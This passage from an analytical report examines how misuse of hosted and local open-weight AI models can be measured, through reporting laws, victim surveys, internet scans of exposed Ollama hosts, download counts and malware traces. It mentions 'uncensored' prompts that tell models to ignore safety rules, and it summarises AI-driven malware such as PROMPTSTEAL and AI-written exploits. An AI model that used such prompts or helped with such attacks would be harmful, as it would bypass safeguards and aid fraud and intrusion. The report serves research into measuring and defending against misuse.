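| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Yes, if the model falls in this class | Not merely for hosting it | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Only if it also provides or deploys such a system | Only if it also provides or deploys such a system | Not for ordinary private use |
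| SB 53 and, from 2027, the RAISE Act | Yes, if it is a frontier developer | No | No |
| US child exploitation law | For material it becomes aware of on its own services | Yes, for material it becomes aware of, if it is a US company | No, but a US platform where the person posts the material must report it once aware |

The frontier laws still apply to a large developer that releases a model's weights, but the developer can report only what it learns about, and it receives no logs from people who download the model. A host has the logs, at least briefly, but the frontier laws apply to it only if it is also a developer. The child exploitation law applies more widely because it depends on where the material appears, not on which model made it. But a host that discards prompts and outputs immediately will seldom become aware of such material.

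Incident reports under the frontier laws would also omit most of the misuse in this comparison, because a romance scam or a single abusive image is far below the threshold for catastrophic harm. None of the three laws requires the reports to be made public, so outside researchers may not be able to count even the cases that companies report.

A new reporting requirement can change the trend in reports as much as a change in crime can. In 2024, the REPORT Act required American companies to report online enticement and child sex trafficking as well as child sexual abuse material. Reports of trafficking rose by 323% in 2025, and NCMEC regards the higher figure as a more realistic picture of a crime that was already widespread. If a similar law required AI companies to report fraud on their services and had the same effect, recorded fraud involving hosted models would more than quadruple, while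 recorded fraud involving local models would not change.

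## Surveys of victims, organisations and users

A change in the law can quadruple the number of reports, so a measure that doesn't depend on reporting, such as a victim survey, is useful. Interviewers ask a sample of people which crimes they have suffered, including those they told nobody about. Criminologists call the crimes that never enter official records the dark figure, and use surveys to estimate its size.

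A survey of AI misuse would not need any provider's logs, so someone defrauded by a person using a local model is as likely to be in the sample as someone defrauded by a person using a hosted one. But victims rarely know which model the fraudster used, or whether the fraudster used one at all. Surveys are therefore better at estimating the total harm than at dividing it between deployment modes.

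### Police counts and household surveys

The US National Crime Victimization Survey and the Crime Survey for England and Wales interview random samples of people, and researchers compare the answers with police figures. *Crime in England and Wales* (Office for National Statistics, 2026) uses the second survey to estimate that there were 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026. Report Fraud, the national reporting service, received 348,944 fraud reports directly. For computer misuse, which covers hacking and viruses, the survey estimate was 817,000 and Report Fraud recorded 62,241. In both cases, the survey estimate is about 13 times the Report Fraud figure.

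The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Fraud and computer misuse in England and Wales* (2026), the Office for National Statistics estimated from its survey that fraud rose by 31% in the year to March 2025, while the number of offences recorded by Action Fraud (Report Fraud's predecessor) fell by 4%. For computer misuse, the survey estimate fell by 32% and the recorded number rose by 36%. An analyst with only the recorded figures would have got the direction wrong for both crimes. Recorded computer misuse went from about 4% of the survey estimate to about 8% in a single year, so a correction based on the previous year's ratio would have given about twice the survey estimate.

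Surveys also have gaps. The English survey leaves out businesses, children under 16, and people in care homes, student halls and prisons. It also can't count people who never realise they were defrauded. Sharon Lohr's *Fighting Fraud with Statistics* makes this point about the American fraud survey, which also misses victims who are unwilling to tell an interviewer.

Interviewers can ask victims whether they reported the crime. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales*, victims reported one in seven frauds and one in fifteen computer misuse offences to Action Fraud or the police in the year to September 2024. In the United States, the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* found that 14% of fraud victims told the police, while 31% told their bank or payment provider and 42%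 told a company's customer service department.

The English and American rates for fraud are almost the same, but they measure different crimes. In 79% of the English frauds the victim had no contact with the offender, often because someone had used the victim's card or bank details. The American survey covers deceptions such as fake prizes, charities and investments, where the victim usually deals with the fraudster.

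### Where the 15% figure came from

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* attributes the 15% reporting rate for cybercrime to the US Department of Justice, but earlier versions of the figure are about fraud. The FBI's *2015 IC3 Report*, from its Internet Crime Complaint Center, gives 15% as the estimated share of fraud victims who report to law enforcement, and the FBI's *2016 Internet Crime Report* repeats it. Both cite the Department of Justice's *Financial Fraud Crime Victims*, a web page from a federal prosecutors' office in Washington state. The page gives no source for the figure.

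The number had already appeared in the Police Executive Research Forum's *Providing Services to Victims of Fraud* (1998), a manual funded by the Justice Department. The manual cites a 1996 report on the costs of crime, but the number probably originated in a telephone survey of 1,246 American adults in November 1991, described in *Victimization of Persons by Fraud* (Titus, Heinzelmann and Boyle, 1995). The manual and the survey both put annual losses at more than $40 billion, and Titus belonged to the working group that reviewed the manual.

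Titus and colleagues found that people reported 15% of incidents to anyone, including consumer agencies. Of those reports, 62% went to law enforcement, or 9% of all incidents. If this is the source of the figure, later documents changed its meaning twice, first to 15% of fraud victims reporting to law enforcement and then to 15% of cybercrime. The survey asked about fake charities, needless car repairs and swindles using premium-rate phone numbers, but nothing on the internet. About three-fifths of the incidents were failed attempts.

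The 15% rate happens to be close to the 2017 survey's figure for American fraud. For computer crime, it may be about twice the true rate, judging by the English figure of one in fifteen.

### The multiplier method

With a reporting rate, an analyst can scale a recorded count up to an estimate of the true number:

estimated cases = recorded cases / share reported

The multiplier is one divided by the share of frauds that victims report. If the police record 1,000 frauds and victims report 14% of them, the multiplier is about 7.1 and the estimate is 7,100 frauds. A witness to a Canadian parliamentary committee, whose evidence appears on openparliament.ca, said that 10% to 15% of victims complain. With that range, the estimate would be between 6,700 and 10,000 frauds. Errors in the share change the estimate more when the share is small. Lowering it from 15% to 10% adds 3,300 cases, but lowering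 it from 5% to 3% adds 13,000.

The rate must also match the type of crime. At the English rates, 1,000 recorded frauds represent about 7,000, while 1,000 recorded hacking and virus offences represent about 15,000. An analyst who used the fraud rate for both would miss more than half of the hacking and virus offences. A rate from another country can produce the same kind of error if victims there have different banks or police, or are more or less likely to complain.

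Scaling up a count of recorded crimes by the rate at which victims report them can mislead, even when both figures cover the same crime, year and country, because reporting and recording are different steps. In the year to March 2025, according to *Fraud Incidents in England and Wales Surge 31% to 4.2 Million*, victims reported one in eight frauds to the police or Action Fraud. Action Fraud recorded 299,046, and multiplying by eight gives 2.4 million, far below the survey's 4.2 million. Part of the difference may be frauds that victims reported to the police, since those reports don't always reach Action Fraud, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation. Some victims may also have remembered a call to their bank as a report to the authorities.

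Financial losses are even harder to estimate. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) estimates that scams cost the United States at least $119 billion a year. Dividing the $16.6 billion that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 by 14% gives the same figure. But 14% is the share of victims who report, not the share of losses reported. People who lose their savings may be more likely to complain than people who lose $100, and if so, dividing by 14% overstates the total.

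The Consumer Federation's estimate, which it calls conservative, would be too high if victims with larger losses were much more likely to report them. Suppose 90 victims lose $100 each and ten lose $10,000 each, and that nine of the first group and five of the second go to the police. Then 14% of victims have reported, with combined losses of $50,900. Dividing those losses by 14% gives about $364,000, over three times the true total of $109,000.

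A single multiplier also can't correct a comparison between deployment modes. In the earlier hypothetical example, observers recorded 300 of 1,000 misuse events in hosted use and two of 200 in local use. Suppose a perfect survey established the overall share recorded, 302 of 1,200 or 25.2%. Dividing both counts by this share gives 1,192 hosted events and eight local ones. The total is right, but the hosted count is still 150 times the local count, when it should be five times. The analyst would need a separate share for each mode, and victims can't supply one unless they know which mode was used to harm them.

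### Fraud complaints that mention AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) was the first in its series to track AI-related complaints separately. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, 22,364 (2.2%) of that year's 1,008,597 complaints referred to AI. Losses in those complaints came to $893 million, or 4.3% of the $20.9 billion total.

The average loss in an AI-related complaint was therefore about $40,000, twice the average for all complaints. This does not show that AI made the frauds more effective. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI. Among all other crimes, complaints that mentioned AI accounted for 2.1% of losses, about the same as their share of all complaints.

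The FBI acknowledges that its AI figures may be too low. A complaint counts only if the victim reports the crime and also mentions AI, so scaling it up requires two shares instead of one:

estimated AI frauds = complaints that mention AI / (share reported × share of those reports that mention AI)

In the 2017 survey, 14% of victims told a police force, which gives a possible value for the first share, although the proportion who complain to the FBI is probably lower. The second share is unknown. The table shows what the 22,364 complaints could represent.

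| Share of AI frauds reported | All reports mention AI | Half mention AI | One in ten mentions AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 160,000 | 320,000 | 1.6 million |
| 7% | 320,000 | 640,000 | 3.2 million |

The highest estimate is 20 times the lowest, and most of that range comes from whether victims notice AI. The complaints may also lead to some overcounting, because someone who put money into a fake "AI trading" scheme might well mention AI even if the fraudster never used it.

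A household survey can set a rough ceiling for some kinds of AI fraud. The English survey found 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025, of which about 880,000 involved contact with the offender. In 39% of those, or about 340,000 cases, the first contact was a phone call, where a cloned voice is most useful. Even if every one of those callers had used a cloned voice, no more than about 8% of frauds against individuals would have begun with one. The true share is presumably far smaller, though the 8% leaves out any cases where a fraudster first wrote by email and phoned later.

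Asking victims of the other 3.3 million frauds about AI would be almost pointless. The thief might have used a model to write the phishing email or malware that captured the card number, but the victim saw only an unfamiliar payment on a bank statement.

### Deepfake nudes among young people

Victims are more likely to recognise AI in sexual deepfakes, because they know that they never posed for the picture. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), by the American child-safety organisation Thorn, reports a survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20. Of those aged 13 to 17, 6% said that they had been direct victims of deepfake nudes, and 10% said that they personally knew someone who had been. The survey can't show how common such abuse is among people over 20.

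If the 6% estimate is right, more than a million American teenagers have been victims. NCMEC's hotline received at least 7,000 reports in 2025 of users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material. The two figures cover different periods, and one counts victims while the other counts reports, but a gap this large suggests that most of these pictures never lead to a report.

Two of the survey's results are somewhat inconsistent. If 6% of teenagers were victims, spread evenly, and everyone had ten friends, 46% would have at least one friend who was a victim, yet only 10% said they knew one. Victims may be concentrated in certain schools or keep quiet. Some respondents may also have misunderstood the question or answered carelessly, which would make 6% too high. When a crime is rare, a few careless answers can inflate the estimate considerably, just as a detector's false positives do.

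Other answers support the idea that victims keep quiet. In Thorn's *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes*, 62% of respondents who had never been targeted expected to turn to a parent if they were, but only 34% of actual victims had done so. An analyst estimating the number of victims from the cases parents had heard about would multiply that count by 1.6 using the first figure and by 2.9 using the second. Reporting rates should therefore come from actual victims, even though the survey probably included only a few dozen.

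### Attacks on organisations

Household surveys exclude businesses, and the Office for Statistics Regulation calls fraud against businesses the main gap in the English figures. Separate surveys fill part of this gap. The British government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey for 2025 to 2026 found that 19% of businesses and 14% of charities had suffered at least one cybercrime in the past year. The Home Office's Economic Crime Survey 2024 found that 27% of businesses with employees had experienced fraud in the previous 12 months. Fake invoices affected 11%, and 7% experienced mandate fraud, in which a criminal persuades a firm to change the bank details for a payment.

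These percentages count victims rather than attacks, so a firm that suffered one fraud counts the same as a firm that suffered 50. The published figures also don't separate out attacks that used AI. Adding a question about AI would only partly solve this because, as *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* points out, many attacks are never investigated deeply enough for the firm to learn whether AI played a part.

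Suppose attackers used AI against 300 of 1,000 firms. If 40% of those 300 firms recognise it, and 20% of the other 700 wrongly blame AI, then 120 + 140 = 260 firms will say that AI was involved. The survey result of 26% is close to the true 30%, although more than half of the firms reporting AI are mistaken. If attackers then use AI against 600 firms, the true share doubles to 60%, but the survey result rises only to 32% (240 + 80 = 320 firms).

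### Asking people what they have made

Offenders can report details that victims don't know, such as which tool was used. In Thorn's survey of 1,200 young people, 2% admitted to having made deepfake nudes of others. Education Week (2025) reports that 71% of these creators had found the technology on social media and 53% through a search engine. But these percentages are based on only about 24 people, so the 71% figure has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 85%, even if the respondents were a random sample.

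The question was also about where creators found a tool, not who ran the model. An app from an app store might alter the picture on the phone or send it to a server, where the model could be open-weight or proprietary. A 15-year-old user would have no reason to know which. These answers suggest that many young creators use ready-made tools, but they can't show how many used each deployment mode.

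People may also deny a crime, even in an anonymous survey. Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner devised in 1965, hides what any one person has done but still reveals the rate for the group. Each respondent spins a spinner that the interviewer can't see. With probability *p*, it points to the statement "I have made a deepfake nude", and otherwise to "I have never made a deepfake nude". The respondent says only whether that statement is true. A "yes" could therefore come from someone who has made one or from someone who hasn't:

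share answering yes = p × true rate + (1 − p) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (share answering yes + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction with sensitivity and specificity both equal to *p*. The spinner adds errors to the answers by design and at a known rate, so the analyst can correct for them. The method fails only if *p* is one-half, when the answers contain no information and the denominator is zero.

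If the true rate is 2% and the spinner has *p* = 0.75, the expected share of "yes" answers is 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.98 = 26%. The formula then recovers the true rate: (0.26 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 2%. Respondents are well protected, because only about 6% of those who answer "yes" have made a deepfake nude.

Randomised response gives less precise estimates than a direct question answered honestly. With 1,200 respondents, its standard error is 2.5 percentage points, larger than the rate itself. If everyone answered a direct question honestly, the standard error would be 0.4 points. Randomised response would need about 47,000 respondents to match that. At a rate this low, it is worth using only if many people would lie when asked directly.

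In principle, the same technique could measure misuse of local models, using a statement such as "I have made a deepfake nude with a model running on my own computer". But if a quarter of creators had done so, the rate would be 0.5%, and even 47,000 respondents would give a standard error of 0.4 points, too large to distinguish that rate from zero. The survey would also miss people who refused to take part and fraudsters who live abroad, and the spinner can't correct for either omission.

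## Scans and usage counts of open-weight models

To turn cases of local misuse into a rate, an analyst needs to know how many people use local models. No company issues accounts to these people, so researchers instead scan the internet for machines that run open-weight models, count downloads, and measure how much text hosting companies process. These figures measure exposure, meaning opportunities for misuse such as a machine that a stranger could take over, but not misuse itself.

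### Ollama hosts that anyone can reach

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it is running on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet, with no password. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* (2026) describes a search for machines that were open in this way. The security company's research team, SentinelLABS, and the internet-scanning company Censys made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries over 293 days.

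The researchers saw about 23,000 hosts, or 13% of the total, more than 100 times each, and these made up nearly 76% of the observations. 36% of hosts appeared only once. An observation means only that the scanner found the host, so the 23,000 could include computers that someone left on for months and never used, although SentinelOne describes the group as generating most of the "activity".

About 48% of the hosts advertised tool use, the ability to call other programs. Ollama reports tool use as a feature of the model, so a host can advertise it even if no tools are connected. SentinelOne nevertheless takes the figure as a sign that the hosts can run code and reach outside systems.

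At least 201 hosts had standard "uncensored" prompts, which tell a model to ignore its safety rules. This is the finding closest to misuse, and it is a lower bound because the researchers could read only the prompts that hosts revealed. According to a Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026), they could see prompts for roughly a quarter of the models. If the hidden prompts resembled the visible ones, about 800 hosts would have had uncensored prompts, or 0.5% of the total. That estimate would still leave out prompts in non-standard wording, users who send their own instructions with each request, and models retrained not to refuse.

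The count of 201 might include legitimate users, such as a novelist using an uncensored prompt to write a murder scene, so it is not a minimum number of criminals. The researchers also judged that 7.5% of the visible prompts, or about 2% of all the models they observed, could enable harmful activity. These percentages describe how people had set up the models, not what anyone asked them to do.

Some accounts report potential misuse as actual misuse. The OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws*, an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, states that hackers are exploiting thousands of models for scams, phishing and child sexual abuse material. The monitor classes this as an incident, in which harm has already happened, rather than a hazard. SentinelOne's report explains what attackers could do with open hosts but documents no case of it. A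 SentinelOne research director told Reuters that some of the use was "obviously criminal", but the story gives no example. An analyst who counted the OECD's entry as a case of misuse would be counting exposed hosts, which belong in the denominator of a misuse rate, as misuse.

SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* was more careful in its claims about crime, as the "could" in its headline shows. But it attributed most of the activity to "transient hosts", the reverse of what SentinelOne found.

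### Why the scans disagree

The total of 175,108 is the number of hosts seen at any time in 293 days, so it is much larger than the number open on one day. *Ollama in the Wild* reports daily scans from February 2025 to February 2026, which found 152,137 addresses in all but only 13,254 on an average day. Epidemiologists would call the daily figure a point prevalence and the yearly total a period prevalence. The yearly total may also count one machine several times, because many home internet connections change their address.

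Some hosts are decoys that security firms set up to attract attackers. In *Ollama Drama* (2025), Censys found Ollama on 21,100 hosts in one day. Over half were on one of Amazon's networks, and most of the hosts there ran at least 49 services, which is very unusual for a real user's machine. After removing hosts with more than 45 services, Censys had about 10,600 left.

*EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, in the newsletter insecurestack, repeats a search that the security team Cisco Talos ran on Shodan, an index of internet-connected devices. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports the most recent count, by the security firm Rapid7.

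| Count | Period | Number of open Ollama hosts |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelOne and Censys | 293 days | 175,108 |
| *Ollama in the Wild*, whole year | February 2025 to February 2026 | 152,137 |
| *Ollama in the Wild*, average day | February 2025 to February 2026 | 13,254 |
| Cisco Talos, using Shodan | September 2025 | 1,139 |
| Censys, all hosts | One day in September 2025 | 21,100 |
| Censys, without likely decoys | The same day | 10,600 |
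| insecurestack, using Shodan | April 2026 | Over 25,000 |
| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |

The two Shodan searches suggest a 22-fold rise in seven months. The newsletter's author accepts that Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama but doubts that this explains the whole increase. It probably doesn't, but it may explain most of it. Daily scans were already finding about 11,500 hosts in the summer of 2025, so Shodan was then listing perhaps a tenth of them. A rise from 11,500 to 25,000 is only about twofold. Comparing April's Shodan figure with Rapid7's November figure would suggest a fall of two-thirds. The series in *Ollama in the Wild* is more useful for following a trend because its method stayed the same, and it rose by 53% over the year.

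*Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys found 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, up 63% in nine months. But 43% of them ran n8n, a program for automating office tasks that can connect to an AI model on someone else's servers, so the 63% increase doesn't measure growth in self-hosted models.

### Open hosts as a sample of local use

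These scans miss Ollama installations that use the default setting or sit behind a router or firewall that blocks outside connections. *Ollama in the Wild* also covers only Ollama's usual port, the numbered channel on which a program listens, while Censys found over a quarter of instances on other ports. Many of the hosts that do appear are rented cloud servers rather than local deployments in the usual sense. Ten cloud companies accounted for 47% of the sightings in *Ollama in the Wild*. SentinelOne placed 56% or 32% of the hosts it found on telecom networks, which include home connections, depending on how it classified them.

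The type of scan also affects which hosts it finds. An address open for 180 days is 180 times as likely to appear in a one-day scan as an address open for a single day. Epidemiologists call this length-biased sampling, as when a one-day survey finds too many patients with long illnesses. In *Ollama in the Wild*, the largest cloud services held 27% of the addresses that appeared on only one day, but 5% of those that appeared on more than 180. A one-day scan therefore gives more weight than a yearly total to long-lived servers at smaller hosting firms, and less to short-lived cloud machines.

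A scan also cannot show who is using a host. Cornelißen reports that 54.8% of Rapid7's hosts showed signs of access by strangers, such as models that someone had loaded from an unfamiliar address. 79% of the hosts listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud, so a request to one of these "local" machines may go to a hosted model. Rapid7 did not test whether those cloud models worked.

Many open hosts may get little use of any kind. When Censys sent two harmless questions to its 10,600 hosts, about 1,500 answered. AI Productivity's *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* reports that 8% to 12% of the servers in one researcher's sample were handling requests whenever the researcher checked. Strangers who find an open server often seem to do no more than look. In *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026), only about 6% of the addresses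 that contacted the decoy servers ever asked a model to generate anything.

The misuse rate on open hosts could be higher or lower than among local users in general. Careful offenders are unlikely to leave a machine open, which would lower the rate, but criminals can take over machines that others have left open, which would raise it. The scans are also poor evidence about image abuse, because they mostly find models such as Llama and Qwen, which mainly produce text, while the offenders studied by the IWF use image generators.

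### Tokens, downloads and derivatives

Usage of open-weight models on company servers is easier to measure. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many companies, connects more than 5 million developers to over 60 providers, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025). OpenRouter counts tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts its traffic at 164 trillion tokens a week by October 2026, up from 12 billion in February 2024.

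Token counts include the same text repeatedly. A coding agent may send the whole conversation history back to the model at every step, so a long task can use far more tokens than the user typed or read. One programmer with an agent may therefore add more to the total than hundreds of people asking short questions.

The open-weight share of usage also depends on the unit of measurement. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) cites an estimate that open-weight models handle about 48% of OpenRouter's tokens, but finds that they earn only about 15% of the revenue. Suppose observers recorded 100 cases of misuse on open-weight models there and 100 on closed ones. Open-weight models would look 1.08 times as prone to misuse as closed models per token, but 5.7 times as prone per dollar.

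OpenRouter's figures leave out requests that customers send directly to a model's host. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) does not use them because they favour models that are hard to get elsewhere. The figures also leave out local use, which may look quite different. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that the Llama share of OpenRouter's open-model tokens fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later. The data covered only the ten most used models each month, so zero means that no Llama model was among them. Yet Meta's Llama was still the most common model family on the hosts that SentinelOne scanned during 2025.

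Download counts include models that people run at home, but they do not show how many people use them. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, explains in *Models Download Stats* that it counts every request for certain files, usually a small configuration file. It counts requests for information about the file even when the file itself is not fetched, so a program that checks for updates whenever it starts can add a download each time. According to the site's *Publisher Analytics*, the standard figures also include repeat downloads by the same user.

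Automated systems add many more downloads. Longpre and colleagues point out that an automatic test run by the developers of vLLM, a program for serving models, repeatedly downloads OPT-125M, an old model that few people use. Longpre and colleagues had access to Hugging Face's internal records, so they could count each user at most once a day. They also excluded downloads of models more than a year old from some of their analyses, because so much of the traffic to old models is automated.

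Lambert and Brand estimate that people and machines had downloaded the leading open language models 2.04 billion times by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. Elsewhere they put the total at over 3 billion, perhaps because they removed suspicious spikes from only one of the figures. Both figures omit downloads from sites such as China's ModelScope. They also omit copies made after a download, so a company that downloads a model once and installs it on 1,000 machines counts once.

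Another measure is the number of derivatives, or models made by adapting an existing one. By February 2026, 69% of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand tracked came from Qwen and 11% from Llama. Derivative counts show which models developers like to modify, but one person can publish dozens of versions, and spam caused a false peak in June 2024 even after filtering. They also miss models that people keep private or trade elsewhere, such as the custom models that offenders share on dark web forums. Adding downloads of derivatives to downloads of the original models does not give the number of users either, because one person may download both.

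Surveys of self-hosting can ask people what they run, but someone who uses a cloud model through Ollama may believe it is running locally. Published research provides a record that does not rely on memory. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) analysed 21 million scientific articles and found that researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of using an open-weight model. However, scientists can use open-weight models through a company's API, so knowing which model they used does not show how it was deployed. Scientists who publish their methods are also unlikely to resemble people who use AI for fraud.

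All these measures go out of date quickly. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a Mozilla report that usage of the most popular open-weight models grew by more than 90% in June 2026. Models that have just become popular tend to grow unusually fast, so open-weight use as a whole probably grew more slowly. But if use nearly doubled in a month and an analyst kept using the old usage figure as the denominator, the estimated misuse rate would be almost twice the true one.

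### From downloads to a misuse rate

Lambert and Brand report that in February 2026 Qwen had 153.6 million downloads and eight other large developers had 71.2 million combined, for a total of about 225 million. Estimating the number of local users from this total requires several assumptions. The ranges below are illustrative guesses, and the calculation also assumes that everyone who downloads a model uses it.

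| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads in the month | 225 million | 225 million |
| Share that people make, rather than automated systems | 2% | 20% |
| Downloads per person | 10 | 2 |
| Active users for each person who downloaded that month | 1 | 4 |
| Share of users who run the model on their own hardware | 40% | 80% |
| **Active local users** | **180,000** | **72 million** |

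The fourth row allows for people who downloaded a model in an earlier month or got it from another site. For the low estimate, 2% of 225 million downloads is 4.5 million. At ten downloads per person, that is 450,000 people, and 40% of them is 180,000. The high estimate is 400 times as large.

That uncertainty carries over to the misuse rate. Suppose we knew that exactly 1,000 people had misused local models that month. The rate would be 0.56% with the low estimate of users and 0.0014% with the high one. If 0.1% of hosted users misused their models, local users would be 5.6 times as likely to do so under the low estimate and about one-seventieth as likely under the high one.

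It would be unlucky for every assumption to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, and each range is a 95% interval that is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, we can combine their widths as follows:

combined width = √[(ln 10)² + (ln 5)² + (ln 4)² + (ln 2)²] ≈ 3.2

Since e^3.2 is about 25, the combined range is 25-fold instead of 400-fold, from about 720,000 to 18 million users. The misuse rate is 0.14% at the lower user count and 0.006% at the higher one. Even this range does not show whether local or hosted users have the higher rate.

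Hugging Face offers some paying publishers a log of individual requests, each with a scrambled user ID or internet address. If such logs showed what share of downloads people made and how many each person made, only the last two assumptions would remain, and the range would shrink to about fivefold. It would actually be somewhat wider, because people can share an address or use more than one.

Estimating from scans takes fewer steps but depends on the share of Ollama installations that are open to the internet, which scans cannot measure. The daily average of 13,254 hosts implies about 265,000 installations if one in 20 is open, and about 13 million if one in 1,000 is.

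The number of misusers is also unknown. If we estimated the 1,000 from ten recorded cases, with a detection probability between 0.1% and 10%, the true number could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000. Combining that with the uncertainty about users in the same way gives a range of about 270-fold for the misuse rate. Perfect download data would narrow this only to about 130-fold, so beyond a certain point, learning about detection is more useful than counting users.

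### What hosts of open weights can see

Companies that rent out servers can tell whether a customer's Ollama port is open without reading any prompts. *Ollama in the Wild* recommends that they warn customers whose ports are open, and the ten largest companies could reach nearly half of the hosts it found. A single round of warnings would not achieve much, because about 6% of open addresses change every day. SentinelOne notes that cloud companies can also disable a machine or revoke its credentials. These measures would give strangers fewer chances to misuse open machines, but they would not reveal what the customers themselves were doing.

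Companies that host open-weight models for customers process every prompt, but many keep none of the text afterwards. Requests that arrive through a service like OpenRouter may be harder for them to judge, because they may not know which of its users sent them. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* reports that 35.8% of the applications on OpenRouter used at least two models in the latest month. If a scammer wrote messages with one model and translated them with another on a different host, each host would see only half of the work, but OpenRouter could link the requests to one account.

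OpenRouter's *The 2025 State of AI Report* draws on metadata from more than 100 trillion tokens, and the company sorts requests into twelve uses, such as programming and translation. These categories describe topics rather than intentions. Half of the classified tokens concern programming, which could include both malware and homework. OpenRouter regularly publishes figures on tokens, requests, spending and topics, which can supply a denominator for hosted open-weight use but not a count of misuse.

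Some abuse on these services may enter public totals through hosts' reports to NCMEC, but those totals do not separate open-weight models from closed ones. Hosts could fill this gap without storing prompts by publishing the total number of requests to each model, how many of them their automatic checks blocked, and how often the checks were wrong.

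## Attack traces, decoy systems and criminal markets

Counts of machines, downloads and tokens measure how much people use open-weight models, but they do not record attacks. Security researchers find traces that attacks leave on victims' computers, attackers' own servers and decoy machines, and in criminal forums. This evidence does not depend on a provider's logs, so it can include attacks that used local models. But a trace often shows that an attacker used AI without showing which model it was or where it ran.

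### What investigators can learn from malware

Malware that contacts a model while running gives investigators the most information. It needs an address for its requests, and it often contains the model's name, a prompt and an access key. Together, these details usually identify the deployment mode. If the attacker only used a model to write the program, the finished code contains none of these details, and investigators have to judge from its style.

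Google's security researchers publish the main series of such cases. It includes Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in November 2025, and later editions from February and May 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) covers the September edition, and Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) covers the November 2026 edition. The table lists the main cases that left traces outside Google's logs.

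| Case | Google's report | Model | Deployment mode | Experiment or real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | November 2025 | Gemini | Hosted | Experiment |
| PROMPTLOCK | November 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | Local | Academic prototype |
| PROMPTSTEAL | November 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder | Open weights served by a third party | Real attack |
| QUIETVAULT | November 2025 | Whatever AI tools the victim has installed | Varies with the victim | Real attack |
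| HONESTCUE | February 2026 | Gemini | Hosted | Probably an experiment |
| COINBAIT | February 2026 | Not named; apparently built with Lovable, an online app builder | Hosted | Real attack |
| PROMPTSPY | May 2026 | Gemini | Hosted | Working malware, no victims named |
| Exploit for an administration tool | May 2026 | Unknown, but probably not Gemini | Unknown | Planned attack, perhaps prevented |
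| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Real attacks |
| Model on a victim's servers | September 2026 | An open-weight model | Open weights on stolen cloud capacity | Real attack |
| Six-hour credential theft | September 2026 | An unnamed coding chatbot | Unknown | Real attack |
| exploit_agent | November 2026 | Frontier and local models | Mixed | Real attack |

Google's report does not name the model behind PROMPTLOCK. ESET, the security company that discovered the program, identified the model as an open-weight OpenAI model running through Ollama, and researchers at New York University later said the program was their own prototype. The only malware in the table designed around a purely local model was therefore not made by criminals.

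PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware that Google saw querying a language model in a live operation. APT28, a Russian state hacking group, used it against Ukraine. The malware sent requests to Qwen, an open-weight model, through Hugging Face's API, probably with stolen access tokens. The prompts therefore passed through a company's servers, where any records would probably have been under the names of the tokens' owners. An analyst who sorted cases by model would put PROMPTSTEAL under "open-weight" and might wrongly assume that nobody could have seen the prompts.

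Including experiments changes which model seems most popular with attackers. Three of the programs in the table call Gemini, more than any other model. But two of those are experiments, or probably are, and Google names no victims of the third. Of the seven rows with real attacks, only the one for PROMPTSTEAL lists the exact model, which is Qwen.

This doesn't mean attackers rarely use Gemini in earnest. Google's reports also describe many state-backed groups that asked Gemini for help with research, translation and code. In late 2025, an attacker that Google calls UNC6418 and has not linked to any known group or state used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and account credentials, and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all of those accounts. Google could connect the searches to the phishing because it had Gemini's logs. An investigator working for one of the victims would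 have had only a phishing message, which looks much the same whoever or whatever wrote it.

When a model helps to write malware, the code may contain clues. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described an exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's developer, which criminals planned to use on a large scale. Google had high confidence that a model had helped to find the flaw and write the exploit, because the code contained textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and an invented severity score. The source code of CANFAIL, malware that attackers used against Ukrainian organisations, had comments explaining that some blocks of code did nothing. The malware LONGSTREAM checked the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times, apparently to look harmless.

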